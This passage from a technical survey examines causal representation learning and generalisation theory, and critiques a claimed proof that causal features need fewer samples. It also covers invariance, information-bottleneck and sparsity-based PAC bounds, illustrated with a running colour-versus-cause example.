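| Penalty with a label-dependent prior, I(Z;X\|Y) | 0.811 | 0.469 |
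| Rise in P(Y = 1) when Z is observed to be 1 instead of 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rise in P(Y = 1) when somebody sets Z to 1 instead of 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the second and last rows favour the cause. The second requires knowing which variables are effects, and the last requires an intervention or causal assumptions that can replace one. Yang and colleagues state a sample-complexity theorem for both methods, but its favourable case applies to a representation that already carries the parents' information, so the theorem does not help to find such a representation.

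### Necessary and sufficient causes

Knowing how the labels were produced can supply information missing from the data. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan assume that the image causes the label because annotators look at the image before labelling it, as does Arjovsky and colleagues' fictional student. They also assume that no hidden variable affects both the image and the label. Features within the image can still be correlated. For example, grass and dogs may appear together because of a hidden common cause of the pixels, which Wang and Jordan call the design of the image.

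Under this assumption, intervening to set a representation Z to z means changing the pixels until the feature takes that value, while holding the design fixed, and asking what label the new image would receive. Because Z is computed from X, changing Z requires changing X.

Wang and Jordan judge representations by three probabilities from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Y(Z = z) denotes the label a case would have if someone set Z to z.

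- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y). It asks whether adding the feature to a case that lacks both feature and label would produce the label.
- The probability of necessity is P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y). It asks whether removing the feature from a case that has both would remove the label.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y, Y(Z = z) = y). It asks whether the label would follow the feature in both directions.

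Adding grass to a picture without a dog does not make an annotator write "dog", so grass has a low probability of sufficiency. The combined feature "dog face and four legs" has a low probability of necessity, because erasing one leg removes the combination but the annotator would still see a dog. A dog face alone has a high probability of both sufficiency and necessity.

Wang and Jordan's algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, needs only one data set and no division into environments, because the assumption about annotators rules out effects of the label. The algorithm does not apply to the running example, in which Y determines the colour, and Wang and Jordan leave the extension to general anticausal prediction to future work. Even with suitable labels, estimation is difficult in high-dimensional data, because some pixels or words are nearly determined by others and so seldom change alone. Wang and Jordan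 had to develop separate identification results for this case.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, apply these probabilities to distribution shift. They argue that a feature can have a stable relation to the label and still be a poor basis for prediction. In their example, visible feet are sufficient for recognising a cat but not necessary, so a classifier that relies on them fails on pictures where the feet are hidden. Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. If the task is to tell cats from foxes, a short mouth is both necessary and sufficient.

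Counterfactual probabilities generally cannot be read off from data. Yang and colleagues use a result of Pearl's that makes this possible under two assumptions. Exogeneity means that observing Z and setting Z give the same distribution of Y. Monotonicity means that changing Z from one value to the other never moves the label in the opposite direction to the usual one. The probability of necessity and sufficiency then equals

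P(Y = y|Z = z) − P(Y = y|Z = z̄)

In the running example, this formula gives 0.5 for the cause and 0.8 for the colour, whereas the true values are 0.75 and 0. The figure for the cause is too low because monotonicity fails. In a quarter of cases the noise reverses the label, so setting C to 1 makes Y equal to 0. The figure for the colour is too high because exogeneity fails, and this error wrongly ranks the colour above the cause.

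Their algorithm, CaSN, adds up two kinds of failure, a wrong prediction from z and a prediction that stays the same when z is replaced with z̄. A second network searches for the most damaging z̄ that is more than δ from z. This minimum distance is based on the assumption that representations of different classes are at least δ apart. A Kullback–Leibler penalty compresses the representations, as in a variational bottleneck.

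CaSN builds monotonicity into this objective, but exogeneity depends on the causal graph. Yang and colleagues consider three graphs, each with its own condition:

- Given Z, the input X adds nothing about Y. They prove that the core of the basic objective achieves this.
- Z is independent of the environment. They add a penalty on differences between the representations from different environments.
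- Given Z, the environment adds nothing about Y. They add a penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every training environment.

The choice of condition matters in the running example. C violates the first condition, that X add nothing, because the colour still helps to predict Y when C is known. The full pair of C and colour satisfies it. The second condition, independence from the environment, does not exclude the colour, because both colours are equally common in every environment. Only the third condition separates the two features, provided that the training environments reverse the colour at different rates. Like the second, it requires data with environment labels.

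Yang and colleagues also bound the risk in a new environment by the training risk times the largest ratio of test to training probability, plus a worst-case term for inputs and labels that never occur in training. That ratio is 9 in the running example, because a mismatch between colour and label has probability 0.9 at test and 0.1 in training. If we apply the same argument to ordinary error, the colour rule's training error of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.9. The rule's test error is exactly 0.9, so the bound is accurate but doesn't guarantee that a rule with low training error will have low test error.

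### Combining compression with invariance

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) combined the bottleneck with IRM in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about Y once those features are known, and partially informative if it does.

C is only partially informative about Y, since adding the colour S improves the prediction. Compression alone therefore keeps S, and the comparison between environments has to exclude it. In the two training environments of Arjovsky and colleagues, the probability that Y is 1 given S = 1 is 0.8 and 0.9, so no single predictor based on S is optimal in both. The same is true of predictors based on both C and S, because the probability that Y is 1 given C = 1 and S = 0 is 0.43 in one environment and 0.25 in the other.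 Given C = 1 alone, the probability is 0.75 in both.

Invariance can fail when the causal features are fully informative. Let C be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let Y equal C. Let S also be −1 or +1, and let it agree with C in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. A rule that predicts the sign of C + S/2 is always right, and therefore optimal, in both environments, so it passes an invariance test. But if S takes the values −3 and +3 at test time, the rule is wrong whenever S and C disagree in sign.

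Compression solves this problem. In the environment with 90% agreement, C + S/2 has four possible values and an entropy of 1.47 bits, while C has an entropy of 1 bit. Any representation that allows perfect prediction must determine C, so the one with the lowest entropy contains only C. Environment labels are unnecessary here, because predicting from S alone produces errors in the pooled data. If S had agreed with C in every training case, compression could not have distinguished between them.

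The 2021 paper proves that, in linear classification, adding a bottleneck constraint to invariance repairs key failures of this kind when the invariant features are fully informative. The constraint also preserves the success that invariance already has when those features are partially informative. Both results assume limits on how the test distribution may differ from the training distribution, and the paper proves that some strong limit is unavoidable in linear classification.

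Combining the invariance test with the bottleneck still depends on which environments the training data include. If the colour had been reversed with probability 0.1 in both environments, its relation to the label would have been the same in each. The colour would then have passed the invariance test, and the bottleneck would have selected it over the cause.

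## The claimed proof that causal representations need fewer samples

Yang and colleagues support both CaRR and CaRI with a theorem about sample size. They conclude from it that a representation carrying the information in the target's parents needs fewer examples than one that also contains correlated variables. Their proof adapts a bound on the information bottleneck from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby's *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (2010), which does not discuss causes.

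### The original bound

The bottleneck objective contains I(X;T) and I(Y;T), where T is the compressed version of X. The joint distribution of X and Y is unknown, so a learner uses the frequencies in its sample, which gives the plug-in estimate Î(Y;T). Shamir and colleagues ask how far this estimate can be from the true value when X and Y are discrete.

One of their theorems covers a T that somebody chose before drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate misses I(Y;T) by no more than the sum of two terms, one for deviation and one for bias:

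deviation term = log(m) · (2 + 3|T|) · √( log(4/δ) / (2m) )

bias term = ( |T||Y| + |T| + |Y| − 3 ) / m

|T| and |Y| are the numbers of values that T and Y can take, and m is the number of examples. Logarithms in these bounds are natural, so information is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The proof first shows that changing a single example moves the estimate by at most (3|T| + 2) log(m)/m. The deviation term then follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity strays from its average when no single example has much influence on it. The bias term is needed because entropies computed from frequencies are too low on average.

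Learners usually choose T with the same sample that they use to evaluate it. Another theorem allows for this by holding for every T at once:

|I(Y;T) − Î(Y;T)| ≤ [ √(C log(|Y|/δ)) ( √(|T||X|) log(m) + ½ √|Y| log|T| ) + (2/e)|T| ] / √m

C is a small constant. The leading term grows with √|T|, but also with √|X|, the square root of the number of possible inputs. The proof has six steps:

1. I(Y;T) equals H(T) − H(T|Y), so it is enough to bound the errors in these two entropies.
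2. An error of d in a probability p changes the term p log p by at most d log(1/d), as long as d is no more than 1/e.
3. The encoder p(t|x) is known, so the error in p(t) comes only from the inputs. It equals the sum over x of p(t|x) (p(x) − p̂(x)), where p̂ is the frequency in the sample.
4. Both p(x) and p̂(x) sum to 1, so their differences sum to 0, and subtracting a constant from every p(t|x) leaves the total in step 3 unchanged. Taking their average as the constant, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total by ‖p(x) − p̂(x)‖ √V. V is the sum of squared deviations of p(t|x) from its average over x.
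5. With probability at least 1 − δ, the length ‖p(x) − p̂(x)‖ is at most (2 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√m, however many values X has.
6. V can't exceed |X|/4, and adding up the contributions of all values of T gives the factor √(|T||X|).

The centring in step 4 works because the differences sum to zero. V measures how strongly the code T depends on the input X. If T does not depend on X, V and this part of the bound are both zero, which is correct because T then carries no information to misestimate. Step 5 does not involve T, so the theorem also holds for a T chosen after looking at the data.

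### The causal version

Yang and colleagues write Z for the representation and assume that it is a fixed function of X. Their general case reads

|I(Y;Z) − Î(Y;Z)| ≤ [ √(C log(|Y|/δ)) ( |Y| √|Z| log(m) + ½ √|Z| log|Y| ) + (2/e)|Y| ] / √m

for m of at least (C/4) log(|Y|/δ) |Z| e². In what they call the ideal case, Z equals the parents of Y, and the bound becomes

|I(Y;Z) − Î(Y;Z)| ≤ [ √(C log(|Y|/δ)) ( |Y| √β log(m) + ½ √|Z| log|Y| ) + (2/e)|Y| ] / √m

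for m of at least C log(|Y|/δ) β e². The symbol β stands for the variance of the noise ε in the equation that produces Y from its parents. The only change to the bound itself is that √β replaces the first √|Z|.

The derivation follows the 2010 proof with the roles of the variables exchanged. It writes I(Y;Z) as H(Y) − H(Y|Z) and splits the error in H(Y|Z) into two parts. The first part comes from small errors in the sample frequencies of the codes z. Centring works for this part and gives the term ½ √|Z| log|Y|. The second part comes from small errors in the sample estimate of p(y|z). Here Yang and colleagues introduce the noise ε, average p(y|z,ε) over it, and apply the centring step to obtain a factor √V(p(ε|z)). They bound V by |Z|/4 in the general case and by β in the ideal case, where the parents are independent of the noise.

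To see the size of the claimed gain, suppose that Y has 2 values, Z has 1000, β is 0.3, δ is 0.05, and there are 50,000 examples. Neither version of the theorem gives a value for C, but the smallest value that meets the proof's condition on C here is 6.67.

| | General case | Ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| Term with \|Y\| √\|Z\| or \|Y\| √β | 15.18 nats | 0.26 nats |
| Term with ½ √\|Z\| | 0.24 nats | 0.24 nats |
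| Last term | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Bound on the estimation error | 15.43 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Smallest m that the theorem allows | 45,454 | 55 |

A binary label has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so I(Y;Z) and its estimate both lie between 0 and 0.69. The general bound of 15.4 nats is therefore vacuous. The ideal bound rules out some values, but an estimate of 0.5 nats would still be compatible with a Z that carries no information about Y. Nearly half of the ideal bound comes from the √|Z| term, which knowing the parents does not reduce. Part of the difference between the two bounds arises because the derivation drops a factor of ½ from the leading term of the general case. Restoring it would lower the general bound from 15.4 to 7.8 nats.

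### The condition on m is not a sample complexity

Yang and colleagues read the last row of the table as the sample-complexity result and write that the number of samples needed falls from |Z| to β. But the condition on m only ensures that the inequality in step 2 applies in its convenient form, not that m examples make the estimate accurate. With the 55 examples that the ideal case allows, the ideal bound is 10.5 nats, fifteen times the largest possible value of I(Y;Z), which is 0.69 nats. The bound falls below that value only at about 26,000 examples. Shamir and colleagues have a similar condition in their proof but discard it at the end, because their bound is trivially true whenever the condition fails.

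The theorem also fits poorly with the networks it is meant to explain. It requires a finite number of codes, but Yang and colleagues use representations with 64 continuous coordinates. Even rounding each coordinate to one of two values would leave 2⁶⁴ codes. The √|Z| term alone would then keep the ideal bound above 0.69 nats until the sample reached about 10²⁰ examples.

### What the theorem leaves out

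Even a correct proof of these bounds would not show that causal features reduce the data needed for learning. The theorem takes Z as given, so it leaves out the data needed to find the parents. The 2010 theorem, which holds for every T, does account for choosing a representation, but its bound in the numerical case is at least 243 nats, since X must have at least as many values as Z.

The theorem is also about estimating the information I(Y;Z), which is different from predicting Y. Shamir and colleagues connect the two in a special setting, where a learner labels a document from many words drawn independently from the same class. If the classes are evenly spread, a code that keeps a fraction α of the information about the class needs documents about 1/α times as long for a similar error bound. They call this a first step and leave the general relation between information and classification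 error to future work. On a fixed distribution, the relation need not favour causes. In the running example, the colour keeps 88% of the information that the full input holds about the label, while the cause keeps 31%.

The theorem also compares only upper bounds, which may be far from the true errors. In the numerical case, a standard approximation gives the estimate a bias of about 0.01 nats, far below both bounds, if all the codes are reasonably common. Showing that correlated representations need more data would require a lower bound, meaning a proof that no method can do well with fewer examples.

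With no causal assumption, the tools in the 2010 paper give a better bound than the ideal one. If Z is a deterministic function of X, changing one example lowers one count and raises another in each frequency table. The entropies of Y, of Z and of the pair each change by at most 2 log(m)/m, so the estimate of I(Y;Z) changes by at most 6 log(m)/m, however many values Z has. McDiarmid's inequality then limits the deviation from the average to 0.39 nats, and the bias is at most 0.06 nats. The resulting bound of 0.45 nats is below the 0.51 nats of the ideal case and holds for causes, effects and any mixture of them.

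### The step that replaces |Z| with β

The argument for the ideal case depends entirely on the bound V(p(ε|z)) ≤ β. The objections below, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss, come from comparing their proof with the 2010 one.

The trouble starts before V appears. To bring in the noise, the proof writes the error in p(y|z) as

p̂(y|z) − p(y|z) = Σ_ε p(ε|z) [ p̂(y|z,ε) − p(y|z,ε) ]

The right-hand side of this equation uses the true probabilities of the noise. But p̂(y|z) depends on the frequencies of the noise values in the sample, which differ from those probabilities. In a structural causal model, this difference accounts for the whole error, because z and ε together determine y. Suppose that C = 1 in 100 cases of the running example, and that chance reverses the label in 30 of them instead of the expected 25. The estimate of P(Y = 1|C = 1) is then 0.70, while the true value is 0.75.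 Yet the estimate of y given both C and the noise is exact, so every bracket on the right-hand side is zero.

The centring step doesn't carry over either. In the 2010 proof, the differences p(x) − p̂(x) sum to zero because p and p̂ are both distributions over x. The bracketed terms above are errors in the probability of y, one for each value of the noise, and they need not sum to zero over ε. Subtracting an average from p(ε|z) can therefore change the total, so V is no longer the right factor.

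Independence doesn't lead to β either. In the original, V measures how much p(t|x) varies with x, so its counterpart here would measure how much p(ε|z) varies with z. If the noise is independent of Z, p(ε|z) doesn't vary and the counterpart is 0. The leading term would then vanish, implying that a finite sample of noisy labels reveals p(y|z) without error, which the example of the 100 cases shows is false.

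V could instead measure how p(ε|z) varies across the values of ε, as a sum over ε requires. V would then depend on the probabilities of the noise values, while β depends on the values. The noise in the running example leaves the label unchanged with probability 0.75 and reverses it with probability 0.25, so V is 0.125. If we code these outcomes as 0 and 1, the variance is 0.1875 and the inequality V ≤ β happens to hold. If we code them as 0 and 0.1, the variance drops to 0.0019 and the inequality fails, although the labels are the same.

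A corrected bound would depend on the number of codes in any case. The proof applies the bound from step 5 to probabilities conditional on z, as if all m examples were available to estimate each of them. With 50,000 examples and 1000 equally common codes, each code has only about 50 examples, so its error shrinks with √50 instead of √50,000. This restores the factor of √1000 that the ideal case was supposed to remove. Shamir and colleagues take a similar shortcut for probabilities conditional on y, but with two equally common labels, correcting it adds only a factor of about √2.

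### Why no repair can single out causes

Even a correct argument with a small noise term in place of |Z| would not favour causes as such. The estimate Î(Y;Z) depends only on the observed pairs (z, y), so the distribution of its error depends only on m and the joint distribution of Z and Y. A model in which Z causes Y can have the same joint distribution as a model in which Y causes Z, and the estimate's error then has the same distribution in both.

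Independent noise doesn't distinguish the two models either, because any Z and Y fit an equation Y = f(Z, ε) with ε independent of Z. For a binary Y, let ε be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of Z, and let Y equal 1 whenever ε is below P(Y = 1|Z). This reproduces the joint distribution of Z and Y whether Z is a cause of Y, an effect of Y or neither.

The colour in the running example is an effect of the label, and it has an especially simple equation of this kind. In training, Y equals S reversed with probability 0.1, and the reversals are independent of S because Y is a fair coin flip. If we code a reversal as 1 and no reversal as 0, the noise variance is 0.09 for the colour and 0.1875 for the cause. Replacing |Z| with the noise variance would therefore give the colour the smaller bound. The proof gives no reason to restrict β to the variance of the noise in the real causal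 equation, because it uses no property of that noise that the colour's noise lacks.

The actual errors do not follow β. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0048 nats for the cause and 0.0066 nats for the colour. It is larger for the colour because the colour is more strongly related to the label, not because the colour is an effect. A cause that agreed with the label in 90% of cases would have the same standard deviation as the colour.

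### The theorem for shifted data

The CaRI paper's second theorem covers the case where training and test distributions differ. It assumes that if Z is a sufficient cause of Y, then both p(y|z) and p(z) are the same in training and at test. The general bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test and training distributions of Z and Y. Under the assumption, this divergence is zero when Z is a sufficient cause, and Yang and colleagues conclude that causal representations generalise better under a shift.

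If p(z) and p(y|z) both stay the same, so does the joint distribution of Z and Y. For a predictor that uses only Z, the test problem is then the same as the training problem, whatever else changes in the input. The theorem therefore assumes what it was meant to establish. The assumption is also stronger than the usual argument for causal features requires. For example, the weather stations in Austria and Switzerland differ in their distribution of altitudes. This kind of shift in p(z) is the standard case in which a stable causal mechanism should help, but the theorem's ideal case excludes it.

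Read literally, the general case has another problem. Its bound divides the divergence by √m, so the effect of the shift disappears as the sample grows. If the estimate comes from test data, the shift is irrelevant, because estimation and evaluation use the same distribution. But the theorem is false if the estimate comes from training data. Suppose the colour in the running example becomes independent of the label at test. The true information is then 0, but an estimate from training data converges to 0.37 nats, even though the theorem limits the error to about 0.23 nats with a million training examples.

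The ideal bound is also vacuous in the numerical case. It contains the factor D = 2/min p(z), which is at least 2000 when Z has 1000 values, because the rarest code can't have a probability above 0.001. The theorem multiplies D by an average ratio that, in large samples, is 1 if Z and Y are independent and greater than 1 if they are related. With 50,000 examples, the bound is at least about 45 nats.

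### Other bounds based on information

Other researchers have used information to bound generalisation without referring to causes. Shamir and colleagues prove a version of their bound whose leading term grows with √(|T| I(X;T)). Its constants depend on the distributions of X and Y, and can be very large when there are many possible inputs, because the proof divides by the probability of the rarest input. Any kind of compression lowers the bound. The cause and the colour both take two values and retain 1 bit about the input, so their bounds are equal apart from chance variation in the sample.

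*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) extended this line of work to neural networks. It described each layer by its mutual information with the input and the output, and derived finite-sample bounds from these quantities. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives bounds on generalisation error that grow with the amount of unnecessary information in the hidden layers, instead of with the number of parameters. In many of its experiments, across a range of architectures, generalisation error correlates with this amount.

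I(X;Z|Y) is a natural measure of unnecessary information, and the label-dependent prior of CaRR and CaRI also penalises it. It is lower for the colour than for the cause, so a bound that grew with it would favour the colour. That would be correct on the training distribution, where the colour is the better predictor.

A different approach measures how much the learned rule reveals about the sample. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky published the best-known bound of this type in 2017. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap between error on the distribution and error on the sample is at most

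√( I(sample; rule) / (2m) )

The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which the rule is independent of the sample. There, the rule cannot have been fitted to the sample, so the gap averages zero and is rarely far from zero. The mutual information between the sample and the rule equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their joint distributions in the two situations, and it limits how much larger the average gap can be in the real one.

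Unlike the theorem for CaRR and CaRI, this bound concerns prediction error, and it covers everything the learner does with the data, including the search for a representation. But it has no term for causation either. For example, a learner could pick whichever of the rules "Y equals C" and "Y equals S" makes fewer mistakes on the sample. Its choice carries at most log 2 nats of information about the sample, so with 1000 examples the average gap is at most 0.019. The learner will almost always pick the colour rule, so its choice carries almost no information and the bound is close to zero. The bound is correct on the training distribution, but the colour rule still scores 10% at test.

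The approach also has limits on a single distribution. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, describe a simple class of rules for which every method of empirical risk minimisation must reveal a lot of information about its sample, even if it chooses at random among equally good rules. For such a class, a large value of I(sample; rule) does not show that learning is hard. They also prove that if the learner may depend on the data distribution, every class with finite VC dimension has an empirical risk minimiser that reveals little. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way.)

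### What a sound proof would need

A theorem showing that learning from causal features takes fewer examples would have to bound a predictor's error and count the examples used to find the features. It would also have to specify a family of distributions on which every learner without the causal knowledge needs more examples than some learner with it.

The family has to be restricted because the unrestricted claim is false. Suppose that a learner in the running example sees only one feature and has to decide whether the label usually equals that feature or usually differs from it. If it has no reason to expect one answer over the other, its best strategy is to follow the majority of its examples. To be right with probability at least 95%, it then needs 3 examples if the feature is the colour and 9 if the feature is the cause. The colour requires fewer examples because it agrees with the label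 more often. The resulting rule is also more accurate on the training distribution, at 90% against 75%. A learner restricted to the cause could not reach 80% accuracy on that distribution with any number of examples.

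## PAC bounds when the causal features are known or few

On a fixed distribution, an effect of the target can predict it better than a cause can, so the argument for using causes depends on the distribution changing. It is simplest to begin with unlimited training data, because any drop in performance between training and test then comes from the shift.

### The worst case with unlimited data

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a learner that has data from several environments and must predict a target Y in a new one, from which it has no data. They call a set of features S invariant if the distribution of Y given S is the same in all the environments, including the new one. If every environment results from interventions on one structural causal model, and no intervention changes the equation for Y, then the parents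 of Y form an invariant set.

Let f_S be the predictor that gives the expected value of Y given S. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that f_S has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over all distributions that share the distribution of Y given S. As *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) explains, the proof constructs a distribution on which no other predictor can do better:

1. Take any distribution P in this family. Build Q by keeping the joint distribution of S and Y and drawing the remaining features independently of both.
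2. Q belongs to the family too, because the distribution of Y given S has not changed.
3. f_S uses only S, so it has the same error on P and Q.
4. On Q, the remaining features carry no information about Y, so no predictor has a lower error than f_S.

Any other predictor has at least as large an error on Q as f_S has on P, so no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error than f_S.

Ahuja and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a given collection of environments. They assume that the expected value of Y given the causal representation is the same in every environment, and that the variance of Y around this value is constant. They also assume that in at least one environment the rest of the input adds no information about Y. The causal predictor's error then equals the constant variance in every environment, and no predictor can have a lower error in the environment where the rest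 of the input adds nothing.

In the running example, the causal predictor gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.75 when C is 1 and 0.25 when C is 0. Its squared error is 0.188 in every environment. No predictor can guarantee a lower error if the possible environments include one where the colour matches Y half the time, because the colour there adds no information about Y beyond what C provides.

A learner cannot check from its training data whether S will remain invariant in the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type.

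Their theorem also holds for any invariant set, whether or not it consists of causes. Suppose environments differ only in how often C is 1, and the colour S disagrees with Y 10% of the time in all of them. The distribution of Y given C and S is the same in every environment, so the pair is invariant even though S is an effect of Y. A predictor using both has a squared error of 0.080 in every environment, less than half that of the causal predictor.

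This example contradicts a stronger claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026). Its "Statistical Necessity Theorem" states that any predictor using spurious features has a higher worst-case error than the causal predictor. The proof treats a feature as spurious if its own relation to Y changes between environments, and it assumes that any such change harms a predictor that uses the feature. The colour's relation to Y changes when C becomes more or less common, but a predictor that also uses C can correct for the change.

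*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that the 2015 theorem does not determine which invariant set to use. It gives conditions under which the best choice is the "stable blanket", roughly the features that remain useful for predicting Y after one discards the effects that interventions can disturb and the descendants of those effects. Choosing the invariant set with the lowest training error can be worse. In one of the paper's examples, that rule selects a predictor with a worst-case error of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the stable blanket. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* shows that using every stable feature is not always best either. Whether it is depends on a condition on the causal graph, and when the condition fails, the paper estimates the worst-case error of each subset instead.

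### Shifts of limited size

A rule with a guarantee against every possible shift can be less accurate than a rule without one if only small shifts occur. In the running example, the causal rule is more accurate than the colour rule only if the colour's flip rate, the probability that the colour disagrees with Y, exceeds 25% at test time.

Considering only these two rules is also too narrow. If the flip rate can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error uses both features and gives the colour the weight that would be right at a flip rate of 0.3. The following table gives squared errors.

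| Flip rate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, fitted at 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.208 | 0.335 | 0.591 |
| Both features, fitted at 0.3 | 0.115 | 0.164 | 0.213 | 0.311 |
| Cause only | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

Over the range from 0.1 to 0.3, the compromise has a worst-case error of 0.164, compared with 0.188 for using the cause alone. Ignoring the colour is best only when the range extends to 0.5.

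Anchor regression applies the same idea to linear models. It adds a penalty to ordinary least squares for the part of the prediction error that recorded differences between environments can explain. A larger penalty protects against larger shifts. According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, the method is worst-case optimal over a class of bounded shift interventions.

Some users care about the average environment more than the worst one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the invariant predictor with ordinary least squares on the pooled data in a linear model, where one feature is an effect of Y:

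Z = γY + noise

The coefficient γ varies at random between environments. If its average is zero, the invariant predictor's average error on new environments is no larger than the pooled predictor's. If its average is not zero, the proof covers only cases where γ varies enough, and the pooled predictor can have the lower average error when the environments are similar.

Even this advantage depends on having few training environments, because their average γ may be unrepresentative. With very many environments from the same source as the test environment, pooling finds the linear predictor with the lowest average error, so the invariant predictor, which is also linear, cannot do better on average.

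### Counting rules

A finite sample brings back the in-distribution gap. Suppose that there are twenty binary features, and that some rule based on three of them always gives the right label. The finite-class bound then depends on how many rules the learner has to consider. For ε = δ = 0.05, it gives these numbers:

| What the learner knows | Possible rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
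| Which three features matter | 2⁸ = 256 | 171 |
| That only three of the twenty matter | at most 1,140 × 256 | 312 |
| Nothing about which features matter | 2^1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

Three binary features have 8 joint values, and a rule assigns one of two labels to each, so there are 2⁸ possible rules. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features from twenty, but the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so searching through these choices adds only 141 examples. If the three features are chosen from a million, the bound is 964 examples in total.

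The saving reflects a difference in the number of examples needed, not just a difference between upper bounds. Suppose that all inputs are equally common and that every rule on twenty features is equally likely to be the true one. A learner can then only guess the label of an input it has not seen, and is right half the time. To bring its average error down to 5%, it must see 90% of the 1,048,576 inputs, which takes about 2.4 million examples.

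The numbers would be the same if the three features were effects of Y that determined its label exactly, because the saving comes from sparsity, the fact that few features matter. On a fixed distribution, causal knowledge helps when it tells the learner which few features to use, and reliable information about which three effects to use would help just as much.

The bounds are larger if no rule is perfect, as in the running example. The standard bound for coming within 5 percentage points of the best rule's error is 7,388 examples if the three causal features are known and 13,019 if they must be found among twenty.

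### Sparse rules under a changed distribution

Sparsity can also protect against some shifts. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) begins with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Nothing in the training data rules out a classifier that reverses its answers when that pixel is yellow. Such a classifier depends on one more feature than necessary, so a learner that prefers sparse rules is less likely to choose it.

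They build on a 1989 bound by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, which replaces the logarithm of the number of rules with the VC dimension and so also covers infinite classes. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one. Both use at most k of n features, and h makes no mistakes on the sample. Let A contain every feature that f or h uses. The theorem requires the training and test distributions to overlap on A. More exactly, any event defined by these features that has a probability of at least ε at test must be at least r times as probable in training, for some r between 0 and 1. The other features may change in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has a test error of at most ε if

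m ≥ K · (d + k log n) / (rε) · log(1/(δrε))

K is a constant, and d is the VC dimension of the rules available for any k given features. If the distribution over A does not change, r is 1.

The proof has three steps:

1. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A.
2. If they disagree with probability at least ε at test, the overlap condition implies that they disagree with probability at least rε in training.
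3. The bound of Blumer and colleagues, applied with rε in place of ε, makes it unlikely that any rule this bad fits the whole sample.

The term k log n comes from having to search for the features. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and combining the rules for all these choices raises the VC dimension by only about the logarithm of the number of choices.

Overlap on the features of f alone would not be enough. Aaronson and colleagues give a case where the label equals x₁ and x₂ is always 0 in training. The rule "x₁ XOR x₂" fits every training example, but it is always wrong if x₂ is always 1 at test. A therefore has to include the features of h too, although the learner finds out which features those are only by choosing h.

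For the same reason, sparsity cannot distinguish a cause from a perfect proxy. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in training, the rules "x₁" and "x₂" are equally sparse and fit the data equally well. The theorem's guarantee covers the rule "x₂" only where x₂ still copies x₁. The theorem also assumes that the true rule f stays the same at test, which allows covariate shift but excludes the change of flip rate in the running example. It makes no assumption about whether the features of f are causes or effects of the label.

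Rotating the coordinates, as the first layer of a neural network can do, may make a rule that uses few features seem to use many. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces n coordinates to k. The training and test distributions must then overlap on the subspace spanned by the rows of the true rule's W and the learned rule's W together.

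This generality requires more data. There are infinitely many directions to choose from, but only finitely many sets of coordinates, so the VC dimension can be infinite even if g is a single fixed function. This happens when g is a square wave, because some arbitrarily large sets of points can be given any labels by choosing suitable directions. For functions g built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of limited degree, Aaronson and colleagues obtain a bound that grows in proportion to n instead of log n. They also show that linear growth is unavoidable, since the resulting classifiers include all linear classifiers through the origin, whose VC dimension is n.

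They illustrated the theory by predicting whether people in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regressions on Californian census data and tested them in Texas, using a penalty to control how many of 711 columns each model used. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and dropped to 77.3% with about 702, while accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed. However, weakening the penalty allows larger weights as well as more columns. The last time they weakened it, the model used only about one more column, but accuracy in Texas fell by 1.7 percentage points, so the number of columns cannot fully explain the drop.

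### The domain-adaptation bound

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues published the classical bound for a change of distribution in 2006 and a fuller version in 2010. For a rule h from a class H, trained on D and tested on D′, one form of it is

error on D′ ≤ error on D + disc(D, D′) + λ

Two rules in H may disagree more often under one distribution than under the other. The discrepancy, disc(D, D′), is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in H achieves.

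The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Let f* be the rule that achieves λ. At test, h can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where h and f* disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most disc(D, D′) higher at test than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

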